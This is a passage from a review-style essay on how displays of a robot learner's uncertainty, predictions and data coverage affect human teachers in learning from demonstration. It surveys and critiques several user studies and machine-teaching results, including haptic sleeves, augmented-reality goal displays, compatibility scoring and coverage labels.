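A live display can change what the teacher does next. Grollman (2010), in *Teaching Old Dogs New Tricks*, studied teaching in which a person drives the robot by remote control and receives feedback from the learner while demonstrating. If the feedback shows that the learner is still unsure of a corner, the teacher can drive round it again straight away. But she has to divide her attention between the feedback and the steering.

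A display after the run removes that conflict, but somebody then has to find the few seconds that matter. *VR-DAgger* (2026), a system for teaching dexterous manipulation in virtual reality, uses uncertainty to find them. Its diffusion policy is trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. If dropout is left on afterwards, the network produces slightly different outputs for the same input. The system runs the policy ten times at each moment of the recording and averages the variance of the results across the action's dimensions.

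When a run fails, the software picks the three moments with the highest uncertainty and cuts a two-second clip around each. The supervisor watches these clips on a flat panel inside the headset and supplies a correction, which is added to the training data. The policy retrains after every 50 new samples. The supervisor therefore watches at most six seconds of each failed run and can benefit from the uncertainty estimate without interpreting a variance.

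The teacher's view now depends heavily on the selection rule. Each clip starts only one second before its peak, so if a robot confidently reaches for the wrong object and becomes uncertain only when its grip fails, the clips may show the fumbling but miss the decision that caused it. Unless the software enforces a gap between peaks, the clips can also overlap. At ten readings a second, clips of three consecutive readings would together cover only 2.2 seconds of the run. Because the procedure uses only failed runs, the teacher never sees a run that succeeded by luck.

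In F3MRP, the teacher looks for errors herself. She can see the whole path and select any stretch that looks wrong, whatever the markings indicate. This takes longer, but it lets her catch mistakes the learner made with confidence. A replay tool could open at the uncertain moments and still let her view the rest of the recording.

### How much of the task to show

At a minimum, a display covers the learner's current situation, as the bar graph does in the Tetris study discussed later. F3MRP shows a whole path, so the teacher can see whether low support affects one bend or half the route. Neither display covers places the robot has not visited.

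A map of the workspace can cover those places. In *How Can Everyday Users Efficiently Teach Robots by Demonstrations?*, Sakr, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a view of the real world, to direct novices to the areas where the learner's uncertainty was highest. Such a map helps a teacher choose the next demonstration, but a teacher deciding whether to take over the controls needs to see the learner's current uncertainty.

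Maps and paths are easiest to draw for a wheeled robot, because its position fits on a floor plan. An arm with seven joints can put its hand at the same point in many postures, some well covered by the data and others not. A flat map merges these postures, so it might show good support at a point even when the arm is reaching it in a poorly covered posture. Argall faced a related difficulty when she extended her work from the wheeled robot to a humanoid. Slides by Argall, Sauser and colleagues (2010), titled *Learning and Adapting Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Correction*, list controlling many joints at once as one of the challenges of moving to the humanoid. The teacher corrected the humanoid by touch. *Continuing Robot Skill Learning after Demonstration with Human Feedback* (Argall, 2011) also treats the two robots as needing separate feedback interfaces.

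### Numbers, colours and alarms

A figure such as "72%" carries the most detail, but the teacher has to read it and decide whether 72 is good. Colour is quicker to take in but loses detail at the boundaries. If amber ends at 70%, readings of 69% and 71% get different colours even though the difference may be noise. The red and green indicator discussed later has just two levels. An alarm also has two, but it interrupts the teacher, so she doesn't have to keep checking it. However, it doesn't show her that the score is approaching the threshold.

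Each of these needs a scale. An absolute scale has fixed end points, so 72% means the same thing from day to day. Dividing an uncalibrated score by its maximum gives a percentage, but a teacher will naturally read "72% confident" to mean that the learner will succeed about seven times in ten.

A relative scale avoids that promise by comparing readings with each other. F3MRP compares distances with a distribution of distances, and *VR-DAgger* ranks the moments within a run. Ranking always produces a top three, even in a run where the policy was barely uncertain. Relative scales can also hide progress. If a learner's uncertainty halves everywhere after retraining, a colour scale that stretches from the lowest to the highest reading in each run would look the same as before, and the teacher might conclude that her corrections had achieved nothing.

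### Showing what the learner might do

A teacher can't tell from a confidence figure alone which action it refers to. The motion preview in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* shows the action but not the confidence. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) combines the two. A person steers a robot arm, which tries to infer her goal so that it can help. Augmented reality shows the person trajectories towards the possible goals, with colour and transparency indicating the robot's estimate of how likely each goal is.

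The inference in systems like this usually follows Bayes' rule, which multiplies the earlier probability of each goal by how well that goal explains the person's latest movement:

new probability of goal g ∝ old probability of g × probability of the movement if g is the goal

Suppose a person is equally likely to want any of three cups, and a particular joystick push has probability 0.6 if she wants the left cup, 0.3 if she wants the middle one and 0.1 if she wants the right one. After one push, the robot's probabilities for the cups are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A second push of the same kind makes them about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. On the display, the path to the left cup would become more prominent while the other two faded. A teacher who wants the middle cup could then see that the robot wrongly favors the left one.

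A picture helps only if the teacher is looking at it, so the system also has a wristband that can prompt her by touch when the robot needs guidance. Mullen and colleagues call the picture passive feedback and the prompt active feedback, and an algorithm decides when to give each. In their user study, people who received both taught the robot more efficiently and spent less time interacting with it than people who received only one.

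That comparison supports adding a prompt to a picture, but it does not show how much either adds for a teacher who would otherwise see only the robot. The probabilities are also narrower than confidence in a learned policy, because they cover only which goal the person wants from a list the system already has. If she wants a spoon that is not on the list, the probabilities still add up to 1, and the display can show a bold path to a cup. Goal probabilities do not measure data support, so a designer who wanted to warn of this case would need a separate signal.

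### Uncertainty through touch

Some teachers demonstrate by holding the robot's arm and moving it through the task, and they have to look away from it to check a monitor. Valdivia, Shailly and colleagues (2022), in *Wrapped Haptic Display for Communicating Physical Robot Learning*, covered part of a robot arm with a soft inflatable sleeve whose air pressure signals how uncertain the learner is. Teachers feel the pressure in the hands they are already using to guide the arm.

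In tests, the smallest proportional change in the sleeve's pressure that people reliably noticed (the Weber fraction) averaged 11.4%. If the pressure can triple between its lowest and highest setting, that allows about ten noticeable steps (ln 3 / ln 1.114 ≈ 10). A monitor can display a hundred, but a teacher choosing where to demonstrate next rarely needs to tell 61% from 62%. A more serious limit is that people are generally better at comparing two pressures than at identifying the level of a single one. A sleeve therefore suits messages like "less certain here than a moment ago" better than "42% certain".

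A follow-up, *Wrapping Haptic Displays Around Robot Arms to Communicate Learning* (Valdivia, Habibian and colleagues, 2023), added sleeves that carry several signals at once. People identified these signals with 94.5% accuracy. When participants taught a robot arm by hand, they gave better demonstrations in less time with the haptic display than with a visual one. Haptic displays aren't always better, though, because the benefit depended on where the sleeves were and how the signals were distributed among them. The advantage is also tied to teaching by hand, since a supervisor who watches ten robots from another room isn't holding any of them and is already looking at a screen.

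A comparison between a sleeve and a monitor can't show whether either is better than no display. Suppose teachers score 75 with the sleeve and 60 with the monitor on some measure of demonstration quality. If teachers with no display score 55, both displays help, and the sleeve helps more. If teachers with no display score 80, both displays make demonstrations worse, though the sleeve does so by less. The sleeve leads the monitor by 15 points in both cases, so distinguishing the two cases requires a group that teaches without a display.

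## Why should seeing the learner's state help a teacher?

The main argument for showing teachers the learner's internal state comes from algorithmic teaching, also known as machine teaching, the branch of learning theory that studies how a teacher who knows the right answer should choose examples so that a learner reaches it quickly. In this literature, a learner's "belief" is the rule it currently uses, or the probabilities it gives to several possible rules. A teacher who knows this belief can work out what each example would change and pick the one that helps most, while one who doesn't has to guess and will use some examples on things the learner already gets right.

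### How few examples a good teacher needs

Suppose a robot should lift light boxes with one arm and heavy boxes with two, and the correct cut-off is 6.2 kg on a scale from 0 to 10 kg. The robot has to learn the cut-off to within 0.01 kg, a thousandth of the range. According to *Distribution Matching for Machine Teaching* (2021), a learner that receives random examples needs on the order of 1/ε of them, where ε is the acceptable error as a fraction of the range, so on the order of a thousand here. A learner that chooses its own questions can halve the remaining range each time, so it needs about log(1/ε), or ten. A teacher who knows the cut-off needs only two examples, such as a 6.195 kg box lifted with one arm and a 6.205 kg box lifted with two.

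This teacher never looks at the learner, but she knows that it is fitting a cut-off on weight. *Teaching a black-box learner* (Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues, 2019) shows how much depends on that knowledge. In one of its constructions, there are 2k objects, each with k measurements, and the learner uses only one of the measurements. A teacher who knows which one needs just two examples. Otherwise she must show all 2k objects, or 100 if there are 50 measurements, because the learner could still get any object she leaves out wrong.

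Their solution is to let the teacher quiz the learner between examples. If t examples would be enough for a teacher who knew how the learner worked, the average number she needs with quizzes is at most

(1 + t·log₂(2m)) · (ln N + ln(1/δ))

Here m is the number of possible examples, N is the number of rules the learner could hold, and δ is a small chance of failure. If t = 2, m and N are both one million, and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 720 examples instead of a million. But the teacher has to check the learner's answer on every possible example in every round, which could take about 42 million checks. Software could collect those answers for a human teacher, but she would still have to judge which ones were wrong.

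### When watching the learner saves nothing

*Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) separates the value of watching a learner from the value of knowing how it works. It compares two teachers who both know the right answer, the learner's starting rule and how the learner tends to change its rule, but only one of them sees which rule the learner holds after each example. If the learner's preference among rules doesn't depend on its current rule, both teachers need the same number of examples.

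Watching the learner also adds nothing if the teacher can predict every change. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied learners that adjust their rule a little after each example. Chen and colleagues point out that these adjustments are deterministic, so a teacher who knows the learner's starting state can calculate every later one.

Watching the learner helps only if it prefers rules close to its current one and some of those rules tie, so that the teacher can't tell which one it will choose. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the learner has marked two rectangles on a grid, only one of which is correct. Suppose the wrong rectangle is a strip of 64 cells. When the teacher marks a cell in the strip as wrong, the learner keeps the part on one side of that cell, and she can't predict which side. If she can see which part remains, she can mark its middle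 each time and remove the strip in about seven examples. Otherwise, she may have to mark all 64 cells.

The saving is sometimes smaller. In another case, the teacher steers the learner across a lattice from the point (2, 2) to (7, 7). This takes at most 15 examples if she can see where the learner is and at least 20 if she can't.

Chen and colleagues also tested the rectangle task on 200 people, with an algorithm as the teacher. The algorithm that tracked people's answers taught them with fewer examples than random selection or a standard algorithm that did not use their current answer. The gain was large when people had to go from two rectangles to one. When the correct answer had two rectangles, the standard algorithm did nearly as well.

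The theory assumes that the teacher knows how each example will change the learner, and that the learner never contradicts an example it has seen. Neither assumption reliably holds when a person corrects a neural network. Because the network is hard to predict, the teacher has more to gain from seeing its state, but also has more difficulty working out which correction would improve it.

### A robot that predicts its teacher's next move

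Huang and colleagues based a form of feedback on this theory. In their task, a person teaches a robot to tidy up by putting objects in the correct bins one at a time. When she picks up an object, the robot indicates which bin it predicts she will use. She then puts the object in the correct bin, and the robot learns from her choice. Johns, Mac Aodha and Brostow had used the same order with human students in *Becoming the Expert* (2015). Their software showed a picture, asked the student to name it, updated its model of the student from the answer and only then revealed the correct name.

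The robot assumes that the teacher chooses bins by a weighted score. The score combines features of the match between object and bin, such as distance, colour and shape, and θ stands for the weights. The robot keeps a probability b(θ) for each possible set of weights. For an object in situation s, it calculates how likely the teacher is to use bin a:

P(a) = Σ_θ p(a | s, θ) · b(θ)

The robot indicates the bin with the highest probability and moves towards it at a speed of

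v = v_max · P(a)

Slow movement therefore means low confidence. After the teacher places the object, the robot updates b(θ) by Bayes' rule, treating her choice of bin as evidence about the weights.

Suppose the robot gives a probability of 0.8 to the rule "nearest bin" and 0.2 to "same shape". The teacher picks up a round cup that is nearest to bin 3 but matches the shape of bin 1. The robot moves towards bin 3 at 80% of full speed. The teacher can now see which wrong rule the robot is using, and that the cup is a good object for correcting it. If bin 3 had been both the nearest bin and the right shape, the robot would have moved there at full speed, and she would have learned nothing about which rule it was following.

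### Two models of a teacher

Before recruiting people, Huang and colleagues simulated two kinds of teacher who use this feedback. The simpler kind, called the iterative teacher, keeps a single running estimate of the robot's weights. She revises it when the robot's prediction or speed differs from what she expected, but not when they match. She also updates it after each demonstration to account for what the robot has just learned.

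The uncertainty-aware teacher allows that she may have misunderstood the learner. She considers several complete models of the learner, which may differ in their starting beliefs or the features they use, and gives each a probability. Suppose she starts with odds of 10:1 that the robot can use shape. After some lessons about shape, the robot still predicts the nearest bin. A learner that can use shape would do this with probability 0.1, say, and one that can't would do it with probability 0.9. The odds fall to 10:9. If the same thing happens again, they fall to 10:81, and she is now 89% sure that the robot can't use shape.

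Both teachers then choose the demonstration they expect to raise the learner's performance most, where performance is the average probability the learner gives to the correct bin. The uncertainty-aware teacher averages the expected result over all her candidates.

### What the simulations found

Each simulated task had three bins and 50 objects, all described by three features. Huang and colleagues introduced one of three mismatches between teacher and learner. The learner started with a strong belief in the wrong weights, ignored one of the three features, or learned separate weights for each bin instead of one general rule. Over 100 trials, feedback improved the teaching only when the learner started with the wrong belief, because no examples could make up for a missing feature or for separate weights.

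With feedback, the uncertainty-aware teacher estimated the learner's performance almost exactly for all three mismatches, so she could tell when more examples had stopped helping. She could also work out which feature the robot was missing. *Teaching with Limited Information on the Learner's Behaviour*, by Cicalese, Filho and colleagues, treats this situation formally, and the teacher there aims for the best rule the learner can hold.

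These simulated teachers had advantages that people lack. The uncertainty-aware teacher's candidate learners always included the true one, whereas a person may never suspect that a robot can't use shape. Both teachers also knew the formula for the robot's speed and treated the speed they observed as accurate to within about 5% of the maximum.

### Did the feedback help real teachers?

Huang and colleagues then recruited 87 people online to teach a virtual character. Three bins stood in the middle of two rings of objects. Objects in the inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and objects in the outer ring belonged in the bin with the same shape. Participants had to teach both rules with as few examples as they could. Everyone taught one session without feedback and then one with it. In the feedback session, the character moved to the bin it expected the teacher to choose and announced its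 guess.

Each participant taught a character with one of three starting beliefs.

| Learner's starting belief | Effect of feedback on the learner's final performance | Effect of feedback on the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| No preference among rules | No difference | Judged the learner's grasp of both rules more accurately |
| Strong preference for the nearest bin | Better | Gave more outer-ring examples, which this learner needed |
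| No ability to use shape | Worse | Judged its grasp of the outer-ring rule more accurately, but gave more examples in total |

These results largely match the simulations, except that feedback made the learner without shape worse. Participants saw it fail on the outer ring and kept giving it outer-ring examples before they realised that it could not learn the rule. Those examples may have weakened the nearest-bin rule it had learned correctly, because a learner that can't use shape has to fit them with its other features. Participants were also less willing to teach this learner again after receiving feedback.

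Feedback may have looked more useful than it was because everyone had already taught the task once before receiving it. Huang and colleagues tried to limit this effect by first giving participants a practice task and a quiz on the rules. They avoided the reverse order because people who had seen feedback would remember how the learner worked. For the test of final performance, they report 1,925 degrees of freedom, although 87 people teaching twice produce only 174 final scores. The analysis probably counted several points from each session as separate observations, which would make a difference look more certain than it is.

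To test the effect of showing confidence, the team gave some participants a character that moved at a fixed speed, which showed its prediction but not its confidence. They tried this with only one of the starting beliefs. Fixed and variable speed did not differ significantly in the learner's final performance, the share of outer-ring examples or the number of examples. Participants who saw only the prediction tended to overestimate how well the learner knew the outer-ring rule, perhaps because they assumed that it was always confident. Yet they found it easier to decide when to stop teaching and were happier to teach the character again. Huang and colleagues suggest that a constant speed was easier to reason about.

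### Gaze as feedback

A robot can also show its prediction by looking at something. Andrea Thomaz, supervised by Cynthia Breazeal at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested a similar idea in *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006). Players of an online game taught a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie learned by trial and error, and players could reward it or direct its attention to an object. In one version, before each action, Sophie looked for a second at the object involved in each of the options it rated about equally good, so more glances meant more uncertainty.

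Players who saw the glances gave 48% of their guidance when Sophie had three or more such options, compared with 36% for players who didn't see them. They gave 79% of their guidance when she had three or fewer, compared with 85% for the other players. (Situations with exactly three options count in both categories, so each group of players' percentages add up to more than 100%.) Both differences were statistically significant in one-sided tests. Thomaz concludes that gaze helped people give guidance when the learner needed it.

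Some of the effect may have come from timing. Sophie glanced more when uncertain, and the extra glances lengthened the pause, which gave players more time to respond. The version without gaze always paused for the same time. The glances also showed players which objects Sophie was choosing between, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of showing uncertainty.

Huang and colleagues tested gaze on a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels. Seventeen students taught it to sort real objects by the same two rules, first without feedback and then with it. When a student picked up an object, the robot turned its head towards the bin it predicted the student would use, and it turned more slowly when its confidence was lower. The robot started with a strong bias towards the nearest bin, the case in which feedback had helped most online. Nobody told the students what the head movements meant.

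Nine of the 17 worked out that the gaze reflected the robot's belief about the sorting rule. With feedback, these nine gave more outer-ring examples (p < 0.02) and their robots learned better (p = 0.01). They also judged the robot's grasp of the inner-ring rule more accurately, but not of the outer-ring rule. The other eight, who thought the robot was watching where the object came from or nodding to show that it understood, showed none of these improvements with feedback.

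Even so, the eight students who misread the gaze said it helped them tell what the robot knew and when to stop teaching, so a questionnaire alone can't establish that a display works. The better results of the other nine are only suggestive, because the group was small and students who worked out the gaze may also have been more attentive teachers. Huang and colleagues treat the findings as trends. The robot also signalled its confidence through the speed of its head movements, but almost nobody noticed that the speed varied.

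### What the learner believes and how strongly

A prediction might help a teacher even when confidence adds little, partly because it points to the mistake. A learner that is 80% sure of "nearest bin" and one that is 80% sure of "same shape" move at the same speed, so a teacher who sees only the speed can't tell which rule to correct. She could tell from a single well-chosen object, because the two learners would move to different bins.

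Seeing the learner's confidence helps a teacher judge how much correction it needs, though in repeated teaching she soon finds that out anyway. Suppose each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the right rule by nine. A learner that gives the wrong rule a probability of 0.55 switches to the right one after one demonstration. A learner that gives it 0.95 is still at 0.68 after the first and needs a second. Without knowing these numbers, the teacher can give one demonstration, see that the next prediction is still wrong, and give another. Seeing confidence would be more useful if demonstrations were hard to provide or a wrong prediction could do damage.

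Seeing the learner's confidence is also more valuable when the prediction is correct. With three bins, a learner guessing at random will pick the right one about a third of the time. A teacher who sees only the prediction can't tell whether the learner has learned the rule or guessed luckily. This would explain why teachers who saw no confidence tended to overestimate how well the learner had learned the outer-ring rule.

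In theory, a teacher can learn a great deal from how confident a learner is. *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) studies a teacher who can't see the learner's weights but can ask it questions. Suppose the learner multiplies two features by two weights, adds the results, and turns the total z into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The teacher can reverse the last step with z = ln(p / (1 − p)). If the learner answers 88% to an item that has only the first feature, its first weight is about 2. If it answers 27% to an item that has only the second, its second weight is about −1. In general, the teacher can recover all d weights exactly by asking d suitable questions.

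If the learner answers only yes or no, the same two questions show only that the first weight is positive and the second negative. The number of questions the teacher needs then grows roughly with d², and she can only approximate the weights, whose overall size she must know beforehand. In an experiment with artificial data, a teacher limited to yes-or-no answers still taught almost as fast as one who could see the learner completely, not counting the time spent on questions. Both taught much faster than random examples did.

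Those teachers were programs that could read a probability exactly. Huang and colleagues gave people the same kind of information through the speed of a movement, and the PR2 study suggests that few of them would have noticed it. Their result is therefore weak evidence against showing confidence in a form that people can read easily, such as a number or a bar. It also comes from one simple sorting task, in which the learner predicted one of three bins and the teacher knew at once whether it was right. A driver who sees the path a car is about to take through a bend may not be able to tell whether the path is good, so the car's confidence could give her information that the prediction doesn't.

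## Do teachers who see a display give better demonstrations and corrections?

Several experiments have tested whether extra information helps teachers by giving it to some and not others, training a policy on each person's data, and comparing how well the policies work. The teachers who received the information usually produced better policies. In most of these experiments, though, they saw example videos, simulated test runs or warnings about the robot's physical limits, sometimes several of these at once, rather than the learner's confidence.

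### Scoring a demonstration against the existing policy

New demonstrations can make a policy worse because people do the same task in different ways. Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022), in *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, studied this with a simulated robot arm that puts a nut on a peg. One person moved across the table and then down to the nut, while another moved down and then across. Either route works, but a policy trained mostly on one person's demonstrations and then given a few of the other's may follow the usual route for most of the movement, then switch to the new one and fail.

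Who gives the extra demonstrations can have a large effect on a policy's success. In a task with a square nut, a policy trained on 50 demonstrations from one skilled person succeeded in 38.7% of attempts. Adding 50 more from the same person raised its success rate to 54.3%, but adding 50 from a less compatible person lowered it to 27.3%.

Gandhi and colleagues score each new action from 0 to 1 by how well it fits the existing policy. The score uses two measurements. One is d, the squared difference between the action the person took and the action the policy would have taken. The other is novelty, which is how much five separately trained networks disagree about what to do in that situation. The score M is

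M = 1 − min(d / λ, 1) if novelty is below η

M = 1 otherwise

When the networks agree, the policy has a settled way of acting, and a different action will conflict with its data. The formula accepts any action when they disagree, because there is little to conflict with. The team set the thresholds λ and η by comparing a compatible demonstration with an incompatible one. For a round nut, λ was 0.35 and η was 0.05. In a familiar situation, an action with d = 0.07 scores 0.8, and one with d = 0.35 or more scores 0. If the novelty were 0.06, which is above η, both would score 1.

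M measures how closely a demonstration agrees with the policy, not how good it is. If all five networks confidently choose a bad grasp, a teacher who demonstrates a very different, better grasp scores 0, while one who copies the policy exactly gets a perfect score but adds little. In an unfamiliar situation, even a fumbled demonstration scores 1. Gandhi and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the original demonstrations as the right way to do the task. If those demonstrations show cereal being poured before milk, the software will steer every later teacher towards that order.

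To check the score, the team removed low-scoring actions from demonstrations already recorded. For the least compatible person in the square-nut task, this raised success from 27.3% to 37.3%, almost the rate before that person's demonstrations were added. Filtering didn't always help. In a task where the robot puts a hammer in a drawer, one person's demonstrations cut success from 24.7% to 4%, and it stayed at 4% after filtering.

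### Red and green feedback

Gandhi and colleagues then built an interface that uses the score while people teach.

1. The person watches five examples from the original demonstrations.
2. She gives a demonstration of her own. An indicator shows green when her current action is compatible with the policy and red when it is not.
3. If more than 5% of her actions score 0, the software rejects the demonstration. It replays the three least compatible stretches and shows her a similar demonstration from the original set.
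4. She tries again, until the software has accepted enough demonstrations.

People in the "informed" condition used this interface. People in the "naive" condition practised with the controls and then demonstrated without guidance. The table gives the average success rates of the policies. The filtered column gives the rates for policies trained on the naive data after the team removed the low-scoring actions.

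| Task | Participants | Original policy | Naive | Naive, filtered | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round nut, simulated | 16, in two groups | 13.3% | 9.6% | 9.7% | 15.7% |
| Hammer in drawer, simulated | 4, each in both conditions | 24.7% | 20.8% | 22.0% | 31.8% |
| Food plating, real robot | 4, each in both conditions | 60% | 30% | Not reported | 85% |

The round-nut study has the best design because it randomly assigned participants to see the interface (informed) or not (naive). Each person gave ten successful demonstrations. Six of the eight informed participants improved the original policy, compared with one of the eight naive participants. A t-test on the 16 success rates gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the robots still performed poorly, and the informed participants' success rates ranged from 5.3% to 25.3%.

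In the other two tasks, everyone taught in the naive condition first. They had already given five demonstrations before they saw the interface, so practice could explain some of the improvement. It is unlikely to explain all of the 55-point difference in food plating, where the robot slides a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The original teacher always tilted the pan forwards, but people in the naive condition sometimes tilted it sideways. One policy that learned from both styles moved sideways and forwards before failing.

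### Was it the indicator or the examples?

The informed participants watched example videos, got live red and green feedback, had bad attempts rejected, and saw their mistakes replayed beside a better demonstration. The naive participants got none of this, so the experiments can't show how much the live feedback contributed.

The examples are a serious rival explanation, particularly for food plating. Anyone who watches five human-guided runs in which the pan tilts forwards can copy the motion without feedback from a red light. Gandhi and colleagues cite earlier work by Gopalan and colleagues, in which only a third of demonstrators gave compatible demonstrations when they had no videos or specific subtasks to guide them. Rejection could also have helped by giving people more practice, since a rejected attempt meant another try.

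If the interface worked simply by keeping bad actions out of the training set, filtering them out afterwards should have worked nearly as well, but in the round-nut task filtering raised the average only from 9.6% to 9.7%. The informed participants must have demonstrated differently, and the lengths of their demonstrations support this. In food plating, the original demonstrations averaged 307 time steps, the naive ones 264 and the informed ones 278. The informed participants slowed down to match the original style, even though quicker demonstrations would have been less work.

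However, participants rated the informed condition slightly more mentally demanding (by 0.30 points on a five-point scale) and slightly harder to understand (by 0.37 points). To isolate the indicator's effect, a new study could give everyone the same videos, rejections and replays, but show the live colours to only half the participants.

### Correcting a policy while it runs

All of those participants gave complete demonstrations. Gandhi and colleagues also tried the interface with human-gated correction. Operators helped the robot finish the round-nut task five times without the interface and then five times with it.

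| Operator | Success after naive corrections | Success after informed corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.0% | 25.3% |
| 2 | 18.0% | 23.3% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 21.3% |
| 4 | 29.3% | 32.7% |

The average is 25.65% both with and without the display. Three of the four operators did better with it, but Operator 3's loss cancels out their gains. Both averages are well above the original policy's 13.3%, so the corrections were useful in either condition. Four people are too few to rule out a benefit from the display. Operators took over about equally often in both conditions, so the display didn't discourage them from intervening.

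A display may help less with corrections than with demonstrations. According to Gandhi and colleagues, the policy needed help only at a few critical points, such as picking up the nut. An operator who corrects only those points has fewer chances to introduce a conflicting style. The score also suits corrections less well. An operator takes over because she thinks the policy is wrong, and if the policy's networks all agree on the wrong action, the indicator can turn red when she takes the right one.

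Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, included an experiment on correction with a different kind of display. Twelve people taught a robot arm to fit wooden legs into the base of a small chair. The robot used human-gated DAgger, so participants could stop it at any time, move it to the right position and let it retrain. They taught it in three conditions:

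- In the behaviour-only condition, they learned about the policy by watching the robot move.
- In the screen condition, a monitor also showed the key waypoints the robot had learned, meaning the positions it intended to reach.
- In the augmented-reality condition, a headset showed the same waypoints in the workspace, and a wristband gave signals by touch.

Both displays also highlighted the parts of the task where the robot was unsure what to do. The software trained an ensemble of networks and counted the robot as unsure when the standard deviation of their proposed actions passed 0.45. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of showing uncertainty from that of showing waypoints. Waypoints can reveal mistakes that a confidence reading misses. If all the networks propose reaching for the wrong chair leg, a confidence meter gives no warning, but the teacher can see the waypoint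 on the wrong leg before the arm gets there.

Participants' ratings of how well the robot learned (F(2, 22) = 6.53) and of their trust in it (F(2, 22) = 3.55) differed significantly among the three conditions. Habibian and colleagues conclude that communicating what the robot had learned improved the interaction for both the human and the robot. The ratings alone don't fully support this conclusion, because a test across three conditions doesn't show which of them differed, and higher trust is an improvement only if the robot deserves it. The augmented-reality condition also always combined the headset with the wristband, so the results don't show the separate effect of each.

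### Labels that show data support

Phaijit, Sammut and Johal (2023), in *User Interface Interventions for Improving Robot Learning from Demonstration*, tested a display that showed data support much more directly. Thirty people with no background in AI or robotics wore augmented-reality headsets and taught a virtual robot arm to sort virtual objects. Light-coloured objects with edges belonged in one bin and everything else in the other. The objects came in three shapes and three colours, with two objects for each of the nine combinations. Participants were not told about the duplicates.

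The robot learned a decision tree, a series of questions about shape and colour that ends in a choice of bin. A control group saw no extra information. A second group saw the robot's current tree in the corner of their view, updated after each demonstration. The remaining participants saw one of three labels on each object. "Demonstrated" meant the teacher had already sorted an object with the same shape and colour. "Partially Demonstrated" meant the tree had a path for one of the object's features but not for the combination. "Not Demonstrated" meant the tree had no path for the object.

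Phaijit and colleagues scored the robot's sorting with the F1 score, where 1 is perfect. It combines what share of the items the robot puts in a category belong there and what share of the items that belong there it finds. After five and ten demonstrations, they also asked the teachers which of the nine combinations the robot could now sort, and scored their answers the same way.

| What teachers saw | Robot's F1 after nine demonstrations | Demonstrations needed to teach the whole task | F1 of teachers' predictions about the robot |
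|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 0.69 | 14.3 | 0.77 |
| Live decision tree | 0.94 | 8.7 | 0.98 |
| Coverage labels | 0.97 | 9.0 | 0.94 |

Both displays beat the control on every measure, and neither was significantly better than the other. The study is therefore fairly direct evidence that showing data support can help novices teach.

The labels probably worked by saving teachers from repeating themselves. If the robot has to see all nine combinations, a teacher who picks objects at random, without using the same object twice, needs 13.6 demonstrations on average, close to the control group's 14.3. A teacher who avoids every object marked "Demonstrated" needs exactly nine, and the label group averaged 9.0. This model is rough, since a decision tree can sometimes sort a combination it has never seen. But it suggests that the control group chose examples little better than chance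 because they couldn't remember which combinations they had covered.

The task also made data support unusually easy to show, because a white cube can be matched exactly to an earlier white cube. Two camera images of a kitchen never match exactly, so the software needs a threshold for how similar they must be before it marks a scene as covered, and it can mark scenes wrongly. The teachers' prediction score of 0.98 mainly shows that they could read the decision tree, since someone who can see the whole tree can follow it to the answer for each object. Phaijit and colleagues expect larger trees to be harder to read, and many participants did not understand even this one until someone explained how decision trees work.

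### Showing where the learner succeeds and fails

A display can also show the policy's results instead of an estimate of its confidence. Sena and Howard did this in their maze task. Thirty novices guided the arm by hand in each of three conditions. In one, they got no feedback. In another, the software simulated the robot's path from all 140 starting points after each demonstration, then drew successful paths in green and failures in red over a picture of the maze. The third condition added rules about where to demonstrate next, such as staying within 4 cm of a point where the robot succeeded, in the area with the most failures.

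The median teaching efficiency, or share of the task learned per demonstration, was 7.6% without feedback and 13.4% with the picture, a gain of roughly 76%. Sena and Howard report this as an improvement of about 180%, but that figure is the ratio of the two efficiencies. Adding the rules raised the median to 14%, which was not a significant further improvement.

Participants also trained better robots when they saw the picture. Without feedback, only seven of the 30 participants taught the robot to perform reasonably well, and people tended to stop too early. With the picture, everyone's robot came close to succeeding from the whole starting zone. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because each person taught in all three conditions.

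That picture depends on simulating the whole task quickly. In a second experiment, Sena and Howard recruited 36 workers at a plant-growing site to teach a larger arm to lift plants out of a 100-plant tray and drop them in a bin. Each attempt took the robot about 25 seconds, so testing the whole tray after every demonstration would have taken about 40 minutes each time. They compared four kinds of feedback, with nine people in each group and three sessions per person.

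| Feedback during teaching | Mean teaching efficiency | Redundant demonstrations | Plants neither demonstrated nor learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.78% | 54 | 499 |
| Robot repeats the plant it has just been shown | 13.89% | 51 | 619 |
| Robot tries the four corner plants and the centre plant | 23.54% | 6 | 827 |
| Teacher chooses which plants to test | 15.34% | 39 | 485 |

The reported gain of about 169% is again a ratio, meaning that teachers who saw the five fixed tests were about 1.7 times as efficient as the average of the other groups. The choice of tests seems to have mattered more than having tests at all, since teachers who chose their own did only slightly better than those with no feedback. Replaying the last demonstration helped more narrowly. Nobody in that group demonstrated the wrong plant, which happened three or four times in each of the other groups, but the replay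 gave no information about the rest of the tray.

Nine people, three sessions and 100 plants make 2,700 cases per group. If the counts in the last column describe the robots at the end of each session, the most efficient teachers left about 31% of the plants unlearned, compared with 18% for teachers who had no feedback. This is possible because the efficiency measure favours teachers who stop early. A teacher whose robot can handle 60% of the tray after two demonstrations has an efficiency of 30%, while one whose robot can handle the whole tray after five has an efficiency of 20%, even though most growers would prefer the second robot.

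Sena and Howard suggest that teachers in the five-test group either stopped too soon or ran out of time. Five tests take about two minutes, and sessions lasted at most 15, so teachers had time for six or seven demonstrations. Estimating data support takes a fraction of a second, so it might be a faster way to find gaps in the tray or to choose which plants to test, but their experiment did not try this.

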